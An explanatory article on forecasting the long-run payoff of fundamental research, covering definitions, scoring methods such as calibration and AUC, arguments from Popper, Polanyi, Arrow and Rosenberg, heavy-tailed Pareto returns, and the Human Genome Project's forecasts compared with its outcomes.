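# Forecasting the long-run payoff of fundamental research: methods, record and limits

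## What a forecast of scientific payoff tries to predict

Fundamental research, also called basic research, is done to understand something, without a particular application as its goal. Governments and foundations pay for much of it, partly because they expect it to lead eventually to new treatments, new industries and higher output. The people who approve the money often want to know beforehand how large these benefits will be, when they will come and which projects will produce them. Scientists, economists and officials make these forecasts with methods ranging from panels of reviewers to statistical models of past papers and patents.

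Suppose a microbiologist asks a national research council for £1 million to find out how soil bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and the finance ministry asks the council what the grant will have yielded in 20 years. The council's answer would be an *ex ante* forecast, a prediction made before the research begins. An *ex post* account, written in 2046, would be far easier to produce because people could see by then which results had mattered.

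### Where the demand comes from

Requests like this can be traced to November 1944, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, how the government could support research in peacetime. Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) proposed a new federal agency to fund research in universities and justified the expense by the benefits to health, employment and national security. Bush called basic research "scientific capital", a fund on which later applications draw. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, credits the report with bringing the term "basic research" into common use.

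Bush thought it "statistically" certain that some fraction of the work would lead to highly useful discoveries, but he denied that anyone could accurately predict the results of a single investigation. He expected progress against cancer and heart disease to come from discoveries in subjects unrelated to those diseases. His argument supports funding many projects at once, but it doesn't help an official choose among them.

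Still, justifying public spending by its benefits raises the question of how large they are. The US government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) lists the people who want to know what it returns: congressional appropriators, budget examiners, agency programme officers, state science advisers and philanthropic funders. They need answers on different timelines and tolerate different amounts of uncertainty. Economists' current estimates of the return differ widely. In *The Rate of Return to R&D Investments*, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists, called a meeting on the subject for October 2026 and announced a journal devoted to it.

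### What the words mean

The standard definition of basic research comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the OECD's rules for research statistics. The manual defines it as work to acquire new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". It separates pure basic research, which seeks no economic or social benefit, from oriented basic research, which a funder expects to provide a base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. The bacteria project is pure if the microbiologist is doing it only out of curiosity, and oriented if the council pays for it in the hope of better antibacterial drugs, even though the experiments may be identical. The manual also counts work as research only if its outcome, or at least the time and money needed to reach it, is uncertain at the outset, so some error should be expected in any forecast of research.

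*Payoff* means the benefit that follows from research, and forecasting it requires choosing a measure. The bacteria grant might bring 300 citations, two patents and no treatment, which would make it a success or a failure depending on what the ministry wanted. Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that the amount of labour and capital in use does not explain. If a factory makes more with the same staff and machines because of a better process, its total factor productivity has risen. Strictly, a grant's payoff is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery a year later, the payoff is the benefit of having the discovery a year earlier.

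Much of the benefit of research goes to people who neither paid for it nor did it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, distinguish the private return, which the innovator captures, from the *social return*, the benefit to everyone from a unit of research spending. If a company spends £1 million developing an enzyme and earns £1.5 million from it, while its customers and rivals gain another £4 million, the private return is £1.50 per pound spent and the social return is £5.50.

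The £4 million in this example is a *spillover*, a benefit that reaches people, firms, fields or countries other than the one that did or funded the research. Jones and Summers describe several routes: rivals copy an invention, users gain more from it than they pay, and later inventors build on it. Research can also impose losses on others, as when a firm merely takes customers from its competitors or two teams race to the same result. They argue that the market returns to basic research come entirely from what later inventors build. Their example is genetics, where Mendel's laws, the structure of DNA and the polymerase chain reaction together made a biotechnology industry possible.

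Research spillovers often fall outside the area a funder targeted. Jones and Summers cite a study of extra spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which half of the resulting private-sector patents were outside the targeted disease area. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) reports a finding that each patent by a small firm with a US Department of Energy grant led to about three more by other inventors. A forecaster who counted only the recipients' own patents would miss about three-quarters of the total.

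The *lag* is the time between the research and the benefit. If the microbiologist publishes in 2030 and a hospital first uses a resulting drug in 2048, the lag is 18 years. The ministry's 20-year forecast runs to 2046, so it should count the treatment's benefit as zero. Citations have lags too. A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years before many people begin to cite it.

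Because benefits arrive late, a ministry that wants to compare them with costs has to decide how much a later pound is worth. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which it counts later benefits as worth less than present ones. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, write the present value of what a project brings in year *t* as

PV = (expected benefits in year *t* − expected costs in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

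where *r* is the discount rate. In HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the UK finance ministry set *r* at 3.5% for the first 30 years, which makes £100 of benefit in year 20 worth £50.26 today. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury had commissioned to review the rate, recommended 3%, and the University of York (2026) reports that the government has adopted it. The same £100 is now worth £55.37. Under the 7% that US officials use to add up the costs and savings of regulations, in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, it would be worth £25.84.

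The *benefit-cost ratio* is the present value of all benefits divided by the present value of all costs. If the council spends its £1 million at once and expects £4 million of benefit in year 20, the ratio is 2.2 at a discount rate of 3% and barely above 1 at 7%, though the forecast about bacteria is the same in both cases. A one-in-ten chance of £40 million also counts as an expected £4 million, so a project with a ratio of 2.2 may have a nine-in-ten chance of bringing no benefit.

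### Three levels and four questions

A ministry can ask for a forecast about a *project* (one grant), a *programme* (a set of grants with a common aim, such as all the council's work on bacterial viruses) or a *portfolio* (everything that a funder or a country supports). It can ask whether anything useful will follow, what it will be, when it will come and how much it will be worth.

It is easier to forecast how many grants in a large portfolio will succeed than whether a particular one will. Suppose that each grant in a portfolio of 1,000 has a 10% chance of leading to a patent, independently of the others. The council can then expect about 100 successes, with a roughly 95% chance that the number will lie between about 80 and 120. For the bacteria grant alone, it can say only that a patent is unlikely. Real grants are not fully independent, since a whole field can stall or take off together.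 The number of successes is also more predictable than their value, because one very large success can outweigh hundreds of small ones.

What will be discovered is a different kind of question, and for some discoveries nobody could have answered it in advance. *Prediction and its limits for scientific discovery* (Clauset, 2021) presents a ranking of 17 major discoveries by how unexpected they were, made by Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra. Penicillin and CRISPR gene editing are near the unexpected end. Gravitational waves, the Higgs boson and the human genome sequence are near the other, because theory or earlier evidence had already told scientists what to look for. A forecaster in 1995 could sensibly have estimated when gravitational waves would be detected, but no one in 1925 could have done the same for penicillin, because no one knew there was anything to find.

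### The methods

The methods in use differ in what they need and in what kind of answer comes out.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A grant application and the judgement of a few scientists in the field | A score or rank | Project |
| Impact statement | The applicant's own account of who might benefit and how | Prose, usually without probabilities or dates | Project |
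| Cost-benefit analysis | Estimated costs and benefits for each year, and a discount rate | A present value or a benefit-cost ratio | Programme or portfolio |
| Expert survey | Many specialists' answers to the same question | A typical date or probability, and the spread of opinion | Programme |
| Trend extrapolation | A series of past measurements, such as the cost of sequencing a genome | The likely value in a future year | Programme |
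| Reference class | Past cases similar to the new one | A base rate | Any |
| Statistical or machine-learning model | Data on past papers, people or grants whose outcomes are known | A number or probability for each new case, often for citations or patents | Project |

The best-known peer review scores come from the NIH, which uses reviewers' marks to calculate a *percentile score* for many grant applications. The score shows how an application ranks among comparable ones, so a score of 5 means that about 5% of them received a better mark. Reviewers judge a proposal's merit, so reading the score as a forecast of payoff assumes that merit and payoff are correlated.

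A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast, and its base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome. If 12 of the council's last 100 microbiology grants led to a patent, 12% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the bacteria project will too. Choosing the class is difficult because the project also belongs among grants on viruses, grants to that university and grants of about £1 million, and each set may have a different base rate.

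Cost-benefit analysis comes closest to producing the sum of money the ministry asked for, but the UK Treasury has narrowed its use. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes guidance that officials should use benefit-cost ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. Under that guidance, a proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. On that reading, the council should not use these ratios to rank the bacteria grant against a radio telescope.

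### How a forecast can fail

A forecast can be too vague to check. If a grant applicant writes that the work "could transform antibacterial medicine", nothing that happens before 2046 can contradict the statement. Evaluators can check a more specific forecast, such as "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2046 at least one patent will cite a paper from this grant", but only together with similar forecasts, because a single outcome is consistent with almost any probability.

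The other failures show up when many such claims are scored together, as in this invented example. For each of ten grants, three forecasters give the probability that a patent will cite work from that grant within 20 years.

| Grant | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Did a patent cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 60% | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 65% | 20% | No |
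| 4 | 40% | 80% | 60% | No |
| 5 | 40% | 85% | 20% | Yes |
| 6 | 40% | 75% | 20% | No |
| 7 | 40% | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| 8 | 40% | 70% | 20% | No |
| 9 | 40% | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 60% | No |

*Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them occur. A is perfectly calibrated here, having said 40% ten times and seen four successes. B is badly calibrated, with an average forecast of 80%. B's forecasts are too high on average, an error called *bias*. A council that added them up would promise the ministry eight successes, twice as many as occurred.

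*Discrimination* is the ability to tell in advance which cases will turn out better than others, and B does this best. B gave all four successful grants a higher probability than any of the six failures, while A did not distinguish between the grants at all. So A would be more useful for estimating how many patents to expect from the whole set, and B for choosing which grants to fund. A forecast that is good for a portfolio can be worthless for individual projects, and vice versa.

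The usual score for discrimination is the *AUC*, the share of all pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful grant in which the successful one had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A ties on every pair and scores 12 out of 24, or 0.5, the score expected from chance. B ranks every pair correctly and scores 24 out of 24, or 1.0.

C lies in between. Grants 2, 7 and 9 each rank above four failures and tie with two, scoring 5 points each. Grant 5, which C rated at only 20%, ties with four failures and ranks below two, scoring 2 points. The total is 17 out of 24, an AUC of 0.71. C is also well calibrated, since three of the five grants it rated at 60% succeeded, as did one of the five it rated at 20%.

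The letters stand for "area under the curve". If the council funds grants in order of C's forecasts, highest first, and stops after the 60% group, it funds three-quarters of the successes and one-third of the failures. If it funds every grant, it funds all of both. The curve plots the share of successes funded against the share of failures funded, with straight lines joining the points, starting from zero. The area under it is again 0.71.

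Under AUC, identifying a grant behind a minor laboratory reagent counts as much as identifying one behind a drug that millions of people take, so a forecaster can score well and still miss most of the research's value.

Ten grants are also far too few for a test. Even if each grant had a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, exactly four would succeed only about one time in four, so an excellent forecaster could easily look biased. A fair test needs hundreds of forecasts and, for the ministry's question, a 20-year wait. Many researchers therefore score forecasts against an earlier measure, such as citations after five years, and have to assume that it is a good proxy for the payoff the ministry cares about.

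## Theory: why the returns to discovery should be hard to predict

A fair test of 20-year forecasts takes 20 years, so philosophers and economists have also tried to work out from first principles how predictable the payoff of research can be. Most of their arguments concern single discoveries, but one, about the sizes of payoffs, also casts doubt on forecasts for whole portfolios.

### Popper: nobody can know a discovery before making it

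The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957 against theories, Marxism above all, that claimed to have found laws governing the future of society. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.

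The payoff of research depends on future knowledge even more directly than history does, so step 2 seems to rule out predicting it. Popper defended that step in his preface by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*). For example, if a research council could write down how soil bacteria defend themselves against viruses, it would already have the discovery and wouldn't need to pay a microbiologist to make it. Popper admitted that his argument was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

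Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the defence of step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we do not know now, then we do not know it now, just as students cannot know the exam answers they don't know. It doesn't follow that nobody can correctly guess some of what people will later accept as knowledge. The essay mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set.

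Even after this objection, forecasts of a discovery's content are limited, because nobody can state a discovery in full before someone makes it. But a council can forecast that 12 of the next 100 microbiology grants will lead to a patent without knowing what the patents will cover. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split in systems with many interacting parts, where researchers can derive overall statistical laws and still fail to predict a single response. Popper accepted something close to this. Naimisha Forest reports that he thought his argument was compatible with testing economic theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

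Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the circumstances that produced them change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought unconditional long-range predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system comes close to being all three. A base rate of 12 patents per 100 grants is a trend. Patent law, the price of instruments and the number of rival laboratories all helped to produce it, and a council that applies it to 2046 assumes that they will not change much.

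### Polanyi: the next step is visible only from close by

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, was arguing against people who wanted the state to steer science towards public benefit. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared scientists to people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces equally and sending the helpers to separate rooms would fail, since few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. The helpers do best in sight of one another, each watching for the place that the last piece has just opened up. The argument runs:

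1. Each scientist can competently judge only a small part of science and the areas next to it.
2. Every new result changes which problems are worth attacking next.
3. The people best able to choose the next step are therefore those working nearest to it, after they have seen the last one.
4. A central authority that fixed the steps in advance would lose this knowledge, and progress would almost stop.

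Polanyi added that practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable", because they are by-products of steps that nobody can predict in the first place.

Polanyi's main evidence for step 4 comes from 1945 and 1946, when the body that distributed British university funds asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. One of its recommendations, for a strong school of analytical chemistry, never reached him in Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He concluded that the Royal Society had shown the task to be impossible, much as physicists show that no machine can create energy. This is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, because it comes from a single committee exercise described by a man who had opposed it from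 the start.

Polanyi's own view of grants also relies a good deal on forecasting. He wanted funders to move money from areas with low scientific yields to the "growing points" of science, preferring the most promising scientists and subjects. Judging which are promising is a forecast, so his argument assumes that scientists can tell where good work is likely to come from, at least in areas close to their own and over the next few years. He admitted that they are sometimes wrong, and he denied that anyone can foresee a long sequence of steps or aim it at a chosen benefit. He was also arguing against control, which forecasting doesn't require. A ministry could leave every choice of problem to the scientists and still estimate how many patents their work will produce.

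### Arrow and Nelson: information has no price tag

Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson, economists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked why private firms might do too little research. Their answer also explains why nobody can simply look up what a piece of research will be worth. The reasoning in Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, is this:

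1. Research produces information, and its output can never be predicted perfectly from its inputs.
2. Others can reproduce information at little or no cost, so whoever produces it captures only part of its value.
3. Basic research produces information that people use mainly to do more research, which makes its value more conjectural and harder still to capture.
4. Firms will therefore invest less in research than would be best for society, and the shortfall will be greatest for basic research.

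The value that others get from a discovery is a spillover. If someone finds that a metal resists high heat, for example, no patent system could let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, let alone everyone who tests related metals because of the finding. The discoverer also cannot easily sell the information itself, because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay.

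A benefit that nobody can charge for may still be large and regular, but forecasters lack the usual tools for estimating its value. An investor who wants to know what an office block will earn can start from its price, which already reflects other people's forecasts. The bacteria grant has no such price, and the company accounts of 2046 will record only the part of the benefit that firms kept.

Step 1 rules out perfect prediction, which nobody needs. Arrow compared research to farming. A farmer doesn't know how many bushels a field will yield, but can list the possible weathers and the harvest that goes with each. If the farmer also knows how often each kind of weather comes, he can calculate an expected harvest. Research may not be enough like farming for this to work. Economists call it risk when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and Knightian uncertainty, after the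 economist Frank Knight, when they do not. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) looked back at Arrow's paper and his own of 1959 and thought that neither had gone far enough. In many real cases, he wrote, the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded", so they could hardly have given it a probability.

This objection to probability forecasts is more serious than Popper's, but how serious depends on the question. The council can put a probability on "at least one patent in any field will cite this work", because that covers patents nobody has imagined. It cannot calculate an expected value in pounds by listing the possible uses and multiplying the value of each by its probability, because the list will be incomplete and the missing uses may be the most valuable.

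The uncertainty also varies with the type of research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, placed scientific work on a spectrum from basic research to engineering development and observed that surprises are the norm in basic research but the exception in development. Good theory makes results easier to predict. Charles Goodyear improved rubber by trial and error, whereas the chemists who developed the contact method of making sulphuric acid could work out many results on paper before trying them.

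Arrow concluded that when a line of work is new, the evidence gives little reason to prefer one approach to another, so funders should start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. He also concluded that a government deciding how much to spend can probably do no better than to estimate future rates of return from past ones. In a published comment on the paper, C. J. Hitch, also of RAND, warned about relying on applicants' forecasts instead. Aircraft companies competing for development contracts tended to be optimistic about performance, cost and delivery, and the US Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. When nobody can check forecasts for years, choosing the most attractive one tends to favour those that are too optimistic.

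### Rosenberg: a discovery waits for other inventions

A discovery may be complete, correct and well understood and still have no foreseeable use. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained why in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). His argument comes to this:

1. Most discoveries become useful only in combination with other inventions.
2. Some of those inventions do not exist yet, and the people who will make them are pursuing aims of their own.
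3. Forecasting the use of a discovery therefore means forecasting all the inventions it needs, and that someone will put them together.

The laser, for example, could not carry long-distance telephone calls until there was glass fibre clear enough to take its light.

Polanyi had told a similar story about relativity. In January 1945, someone on a BBC discussion programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story is much better evidence about what people could have foreseen in 1905 than in 1945, when physicists were already building the bomb in secret. Polanyi reckoned that a dozen or more major discoveries had to come between Einstein's theory and the bomb, and Einstein could not have taken account of any of them.

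As a made-up example, suppose that one use of the bacteria research needs three further inventions, each with an even chance of appearing by 2046, independently of the others. The chance that all three appear is one in eight. If there are ten such uses, each needing its own three inventions, the chance that at least one becomes possible is 74%. Dependence on other inventions therefore makes any named use improbable, and its date hard to guess because the use has to wait for the slowest invention. It has much less effect on the forecast that the research will be useful for something.

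An essay published by OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, points out that a government cannot work out how large its science budget should be, or how to divide it among fields, just by expecting unanticipated benefits. The government would also need to know how large those benefits are on average.

### The Pareto law

Arrow's advice to estimate future returns from past ones works only if the average of past returns is stable. Sornette and Zajdenweber argued in *Economic returns of research* that it may not be. They claimed that research payoffs have a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few very large outcomes make up much of the total.

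The best-known distribution of this kind is the Pareto law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. If the smallest possible payoff is *m*, the share of projects that pay more than *x* is

share above *x* = (*m* / *x*)^*μ*

The number *μ* is the *tail exponent*. The smaller it is, the more slowly the share falls as *x* rises, and the more the total depends on the largest outcomes. Sornette and Zajdenweber worked with exponents of about 1.3 to 1.5, which came from film revenues because they had no suitable data on research.

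With a minimum payoff of 1 and an exponent *μ* of 1.5, about 3% of projects pay more than 10, one in 1,000 pays more than 100, and about one in 32,000 pays more than 1,000. The mean is *μ*/(*μ* − 1), the median is 2^(1/*μ*), and the top fraction *q* of projects accounts for a share *q*^(1 − 1/*μ*) of the total. The table compares three exponents.

| | Exponent 3 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
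| Mean payoff | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Median payoff | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Share of the total held by the top 1% of projects | 5% | 22% | 66% |
| Projects needed to halve the error of an average | 4 times as many | 8 times as many | about 2,000 times as many |

The median hardly changes between the last two columns, while the mean nearly quadruples. Someone who had seen only ordinary projects could not tell which column applied, because the columns differ almost entirely in their rare projects. Small errors in the exponent therefore produce large errors in the mean. Sornette and Zajdenweber put the error at about 25% for an exponent estimated from 20 films. If the estimate is 1.5, an error of 25% either way gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9, and the mean could be anything from about 2 to 9.

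Under the law, big successes also have no typical size. Among projects that have already paid more than some threshold *W*₀, the mean payoff is *W*₀ × *μ*/(*μ* − 1). With an exponent *μ* of 1.5, projects that have passed 10 will pay 30 on average, and projects that have passed 1,000 will pay 3,000. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot illustrated this property, the Lindy effect, with a television comedian whose expected future career is proportional to his past exposure. Forecasters therefore can't treat a discovery's success so far as a sign that its benefits are nearly exhausted.

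### Why the variance is infinite and averages settle slowly

The variance measures how widely outcomes spread. It is the mean of the squared payoffs minus the square of the mean payoff. Under the Pareto law with a minimum of 1, the density of projects at payoff *x* is *μ*/*x*^(1+*μ*). To get the mean of the squares, multiply this by *x*² and add up over all payoffs from 1 to some ceiling *T*:

mean of squares up to *T* = *μ* (*T*^(2 − *μ*) − 1) / (2 − *μ*)

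When *μ* is above 2, the power of *T* is negative and the sum approaches a finite limit as the ceiling rises, but when *μ* is below 2 the sum grows without limit. For *μ* = 1.5 the formula becomes 3(√*T* − 1), which is 27 for a ceiling of 100, 297 for a ceiling of 10,000 and 2,997 for a ceiling of a million.

Any actual set of projects has a finite variance, but the variance tends to rise as the set gets bigger, because a bigger set is more likely to include a success larger than any before it. Sornette and Zajdenweber pointed out that this undermines a method drug companies use to value research. The companies treat a research project as an option, a right to invest further if the results are good, and price it with a formula from finance that needs a finite variance. Under a Pareto law with an exponent below 2, the variance they put into the formula would depend mostly on which projects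 happened to be in their records.

The average return across many projects is also hard to predict. Ordinarily, the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projects, so halving it takes four times as many projects. When the exponent *μ* lies between 1 and 2, a generalised central limit theorem applies, and the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of projects raised to the power 1 − 1/*μ*. For an exponent of 1.5, that power is one third, so halving the error takes about eight times as many projects.

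The average payoff becomes predictable only slowly as projects are added, because the largest payoff tends to grow too. Among 1,000 projects with an exponent of 1.5, we should expect about one to pay more than 100, and the presence or absence of a payoff of 100 changes the average by 0.1. Among 8,000 projects, we should expect about one to pay more than 400, and a payoff of 400 changes the average by 0.05. Eight times as many projects therefore only halve the error. With an exponent of 1.1, halving it takes 2,048 times as many.

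### What a short record leaves out

A funder with a short record will usually underestimate the average, and occasionally overestimate it badly. If the exponent is 1.1, projects that pay more than 100 make up only 0.6% of all projects but account for 63% of the expected total. If the council has the results of 100 past grants, there is a 53% chance that they include no such project. In that case its average will be around 4, when the true mean is 11, and nothing in the data will look wrong. If one grant happened to pay 5,000, the average would be above 50.

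Sornette and Zajdenweber simulated the same effect for a whole country. Each year it spends 1% of its national product on research and gets back half that sum multiplied by a random number of at least 1, drawn from a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.3. On average the research returns about twice what it costs, yet the country loses money in the roughly 59% of years when the multiplier is below 2. Almost all the growth comes in a few bursts. Over a few decades the series can look as if it had regular economic cycles, though nothing in the simulation would cause them. When they lowered the average return to about four-thirds of the cost and ran the model for 10,000 years, they found long periods in which the cumulative return fell.

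A ministry reviewing 20 years of such a country's spending could easily conclude that research does not pay, even if it applied Arrow's advice correctly, because the record was too short. Sornette and Zajdenweber drew the same lesson for the US Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required agencies to measure their research against goals set in advance. They thought this was suitable for the middle of the distribution but useless for the tail, where nobody can set such goals.

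### Films as a stand-in for research

How much of this applies to research depends on whether research payoffs follow a Pareto law with an exponent below 2, and film revenues are at best indirect evidence of this. Sornette and Zajdenweber called their choice of data shocking but defended it, arguing that films, like research, need talent, hard work, patience, investment and luck, and that studios must also approve budgets before knowing the result.

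Their main data set is the worldwide box-office revenue of the 100 most successful films of 1993. *Jurassic Park* came first with $868 million, *The Fugitive* second with $349 million, and the hundredth film took about $23 million. The fitted exponent was 1.3. Smaller samples of the top 20 or more films in each year from 1977 to 1994 gave exponents of around 1.5. They also divided each film's revenue by its budget, a ratio closer to the return on a grant, and found an exponent of about 1.55. By that measure the leading film of 1993 was *The Wedding Banquet*, which cost $1 million and earned 23.6 times as much.

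These samples contain only hits, and nearly all of a film's cinema revenue arrives within a year or so. A discovery may pay off over a century, which Sornette and Zajdenweber thought might make the tail of research returns heavier than that of films. They also mentioned two studies of scientists, both of which measured output rather than benefit. Alfred Lotka found that the number of papers per author followed a power law with an exponent of about 1. William Shockley studied 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US and found a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

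Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff's *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000) uses data closer to the payoff itself. In its eight data sets on inventions and innovations from firms and universities, the top tenth of cases took between 48% and 93% of total returns. Under a Pareto law, the top tenth would take 46% with an exponent of 1.5 and 81% with an exponent of 1.1, so the film-based exponents are at least in roughly the right range. The data mostly cover returns to the owners, however, and if Arrow is right, they leave out much of the benefit of basic research.

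Payoffs can be this concentrated and still have finite variance. A log-normal distribution with a wide spread has finite variance, yet it can closely resemble a Pareto law over a large range. We should expect a log-normal distribution if a payoff is the product of many independent factors, as Rosenberg's argument suggests. And no payoff can exceed what the world economy can produce, so the variance of real payoffs must be finite. With enough projects, the ordinary square-root rule would apply.

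It may take a great many projects to get a reliable average, though. Suppose payoffs follow a log-normal distribution in which the natural logarithm of the payoff has a standard deviation of 2. The top tenth of projects then accounts for 76% of the total payoff, well within Scherer and Harhoff's range. The council would need about 5,400 independent grants to bring the standard error of the average payoff down to 10% of the mean. With 1,000 grants, it would be 23%.

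## Case records: what was promised for large research programmes and what followed

Scientists and economists have forecast the payoff of three very large research programmes: the Human Genome Project, the particle colliders at CERN (the European physics laboratory near Geneva) and the attempt to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Their forecasts gave dates, probabilities or sums of money, and by 2026 enough time had passed to check at least part of each one.

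### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded international effort to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its planners forecast the work itself well. In 1988 they allowed 15 years and $3 billion. The project began in October 1990 and was due to end in 2005, but faster methods let its leaders move the deadline up to 2003, which they met. The original budget was about right. The Wellcome Sanger Institute (2025), which did much of the sequencing, puts the cost at $2.7 billion, while Gitlin, a policy analyst at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, puts it at $3.8 billion.

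Forecasts of what doctors would do with the sequence were much less accurate. The best known came from Francis Collins, who directed that institute and led the US part of the project. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a lecture printed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Collins (1999) imagined a 23-year-old smoker called John visiting his doctor in 2010. John has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. A week later he learns that his risk of lung cancer is six times the average and his risk of coronary artery disease two and a half times. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and he gives up smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

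Collins called the case hypothetical and gave no probability that medicine would look like this by 2010. He also warned that new drugs and gene therapies would generally take many more years to develop than tests. Other statements from the period were more direct. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". In 2000 Collins had spoken of a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years, between 2015 and 2020 (quoted in Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth, *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*).

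When 2010 came, Collins marked his own forecasts. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reproduced an old slide with six predictions for that year:

- predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions
- ways to reduce the risk for several of them
- many primary-care doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine
- wide availability of genetic testing for embryos
- a US ban on genetic discrimination
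- continuing inequality of access, especially in poor countries

Collins judged that all six predictions had come true, "with some caveats", but they were much easier to fulfil than those in the lecture. Unequal access was close to certain, a doctor could "begin to practise" genetic medicine by ordering one test, and a test could be available without being much use. John's story depended on tests that told a healthy young man something important about common diseases, and those did not exist. Collins explained why in the same article. Studies comparing the DNA of many people had found hundreds of variants linked to common diseases, but together these accounted for only a small part of the inherited risk. He called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and accepted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

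Other reviews were harsher. Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, reported that ten years of work had left geneticists with little idea of where the inherited causes of common illnesses lay, though by Collins's figures the cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. In 2010 Collins told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years", which moved his forecast date for the transformation from 2015–2020 to 2020–2030. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, concluded that the predictions in the 1999 lecture had failed.

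Assessments in 2025 and 2026 were better but still mixed. UC Santa Cruz's *Twenty-five years after the human genome project, a new era is dawning* (2025) credits the project with tools for diagnosing rare diseases and analysing cancers, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute cites a study that identified the genes responsible for many children's rare developmental disorders. Both institutions worked on the genome and have an interest in its reputation. Independent journalists were less positive: Tech Brew (2025) interviewed scientists and found the field only beginning to meet some expectations, and Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026) also judged that it had met them only in part. The clearest benefits have gone to cancer patients and people with rare inherited disorders, whereas Collins's example was a healthy man who wanted to know his chances of common diseases. Collins was right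 that the sequence would be medically useful, but wrong about when and largely wrong about who would benefit.

### How the genome came to return $141 for every dollar

While doctors were disappointed, economists reported a large return. Battelle (2011), a US research organisation, estimated that genome sequencing and the research and industry around it generated $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010, along with $244 billion of personal income and 3.8 million job-years (a job-year is one person's work for a year). Gitlin puts the return at $141 of economic activity for every federal dollar. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing equipment, commissioned the study.

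Battelle used an input-output model, which is a table of how much each industry buys from every other. An analyst enters some spending, and the model adds up what the recipients buy, what their suppliers buy, and what all the employees spend. Suppose the microbiologist studying soil bacteria spends the council's £1 million on salaries and equipment, and everyone who receives any of it spends 60% of what they get within the country. The total is

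£1 million × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = £1 million / (1 − 0.6) = £2.5 million

The total would be the same if every experiment failed, or if the council spent the £1 million on something other than research and the money went round in the same way. This total is the programme's *spending effect*. The *value of its knowledge* is what people can do because of the research that they could not have done otherwise, which might be worth nothing or billions.

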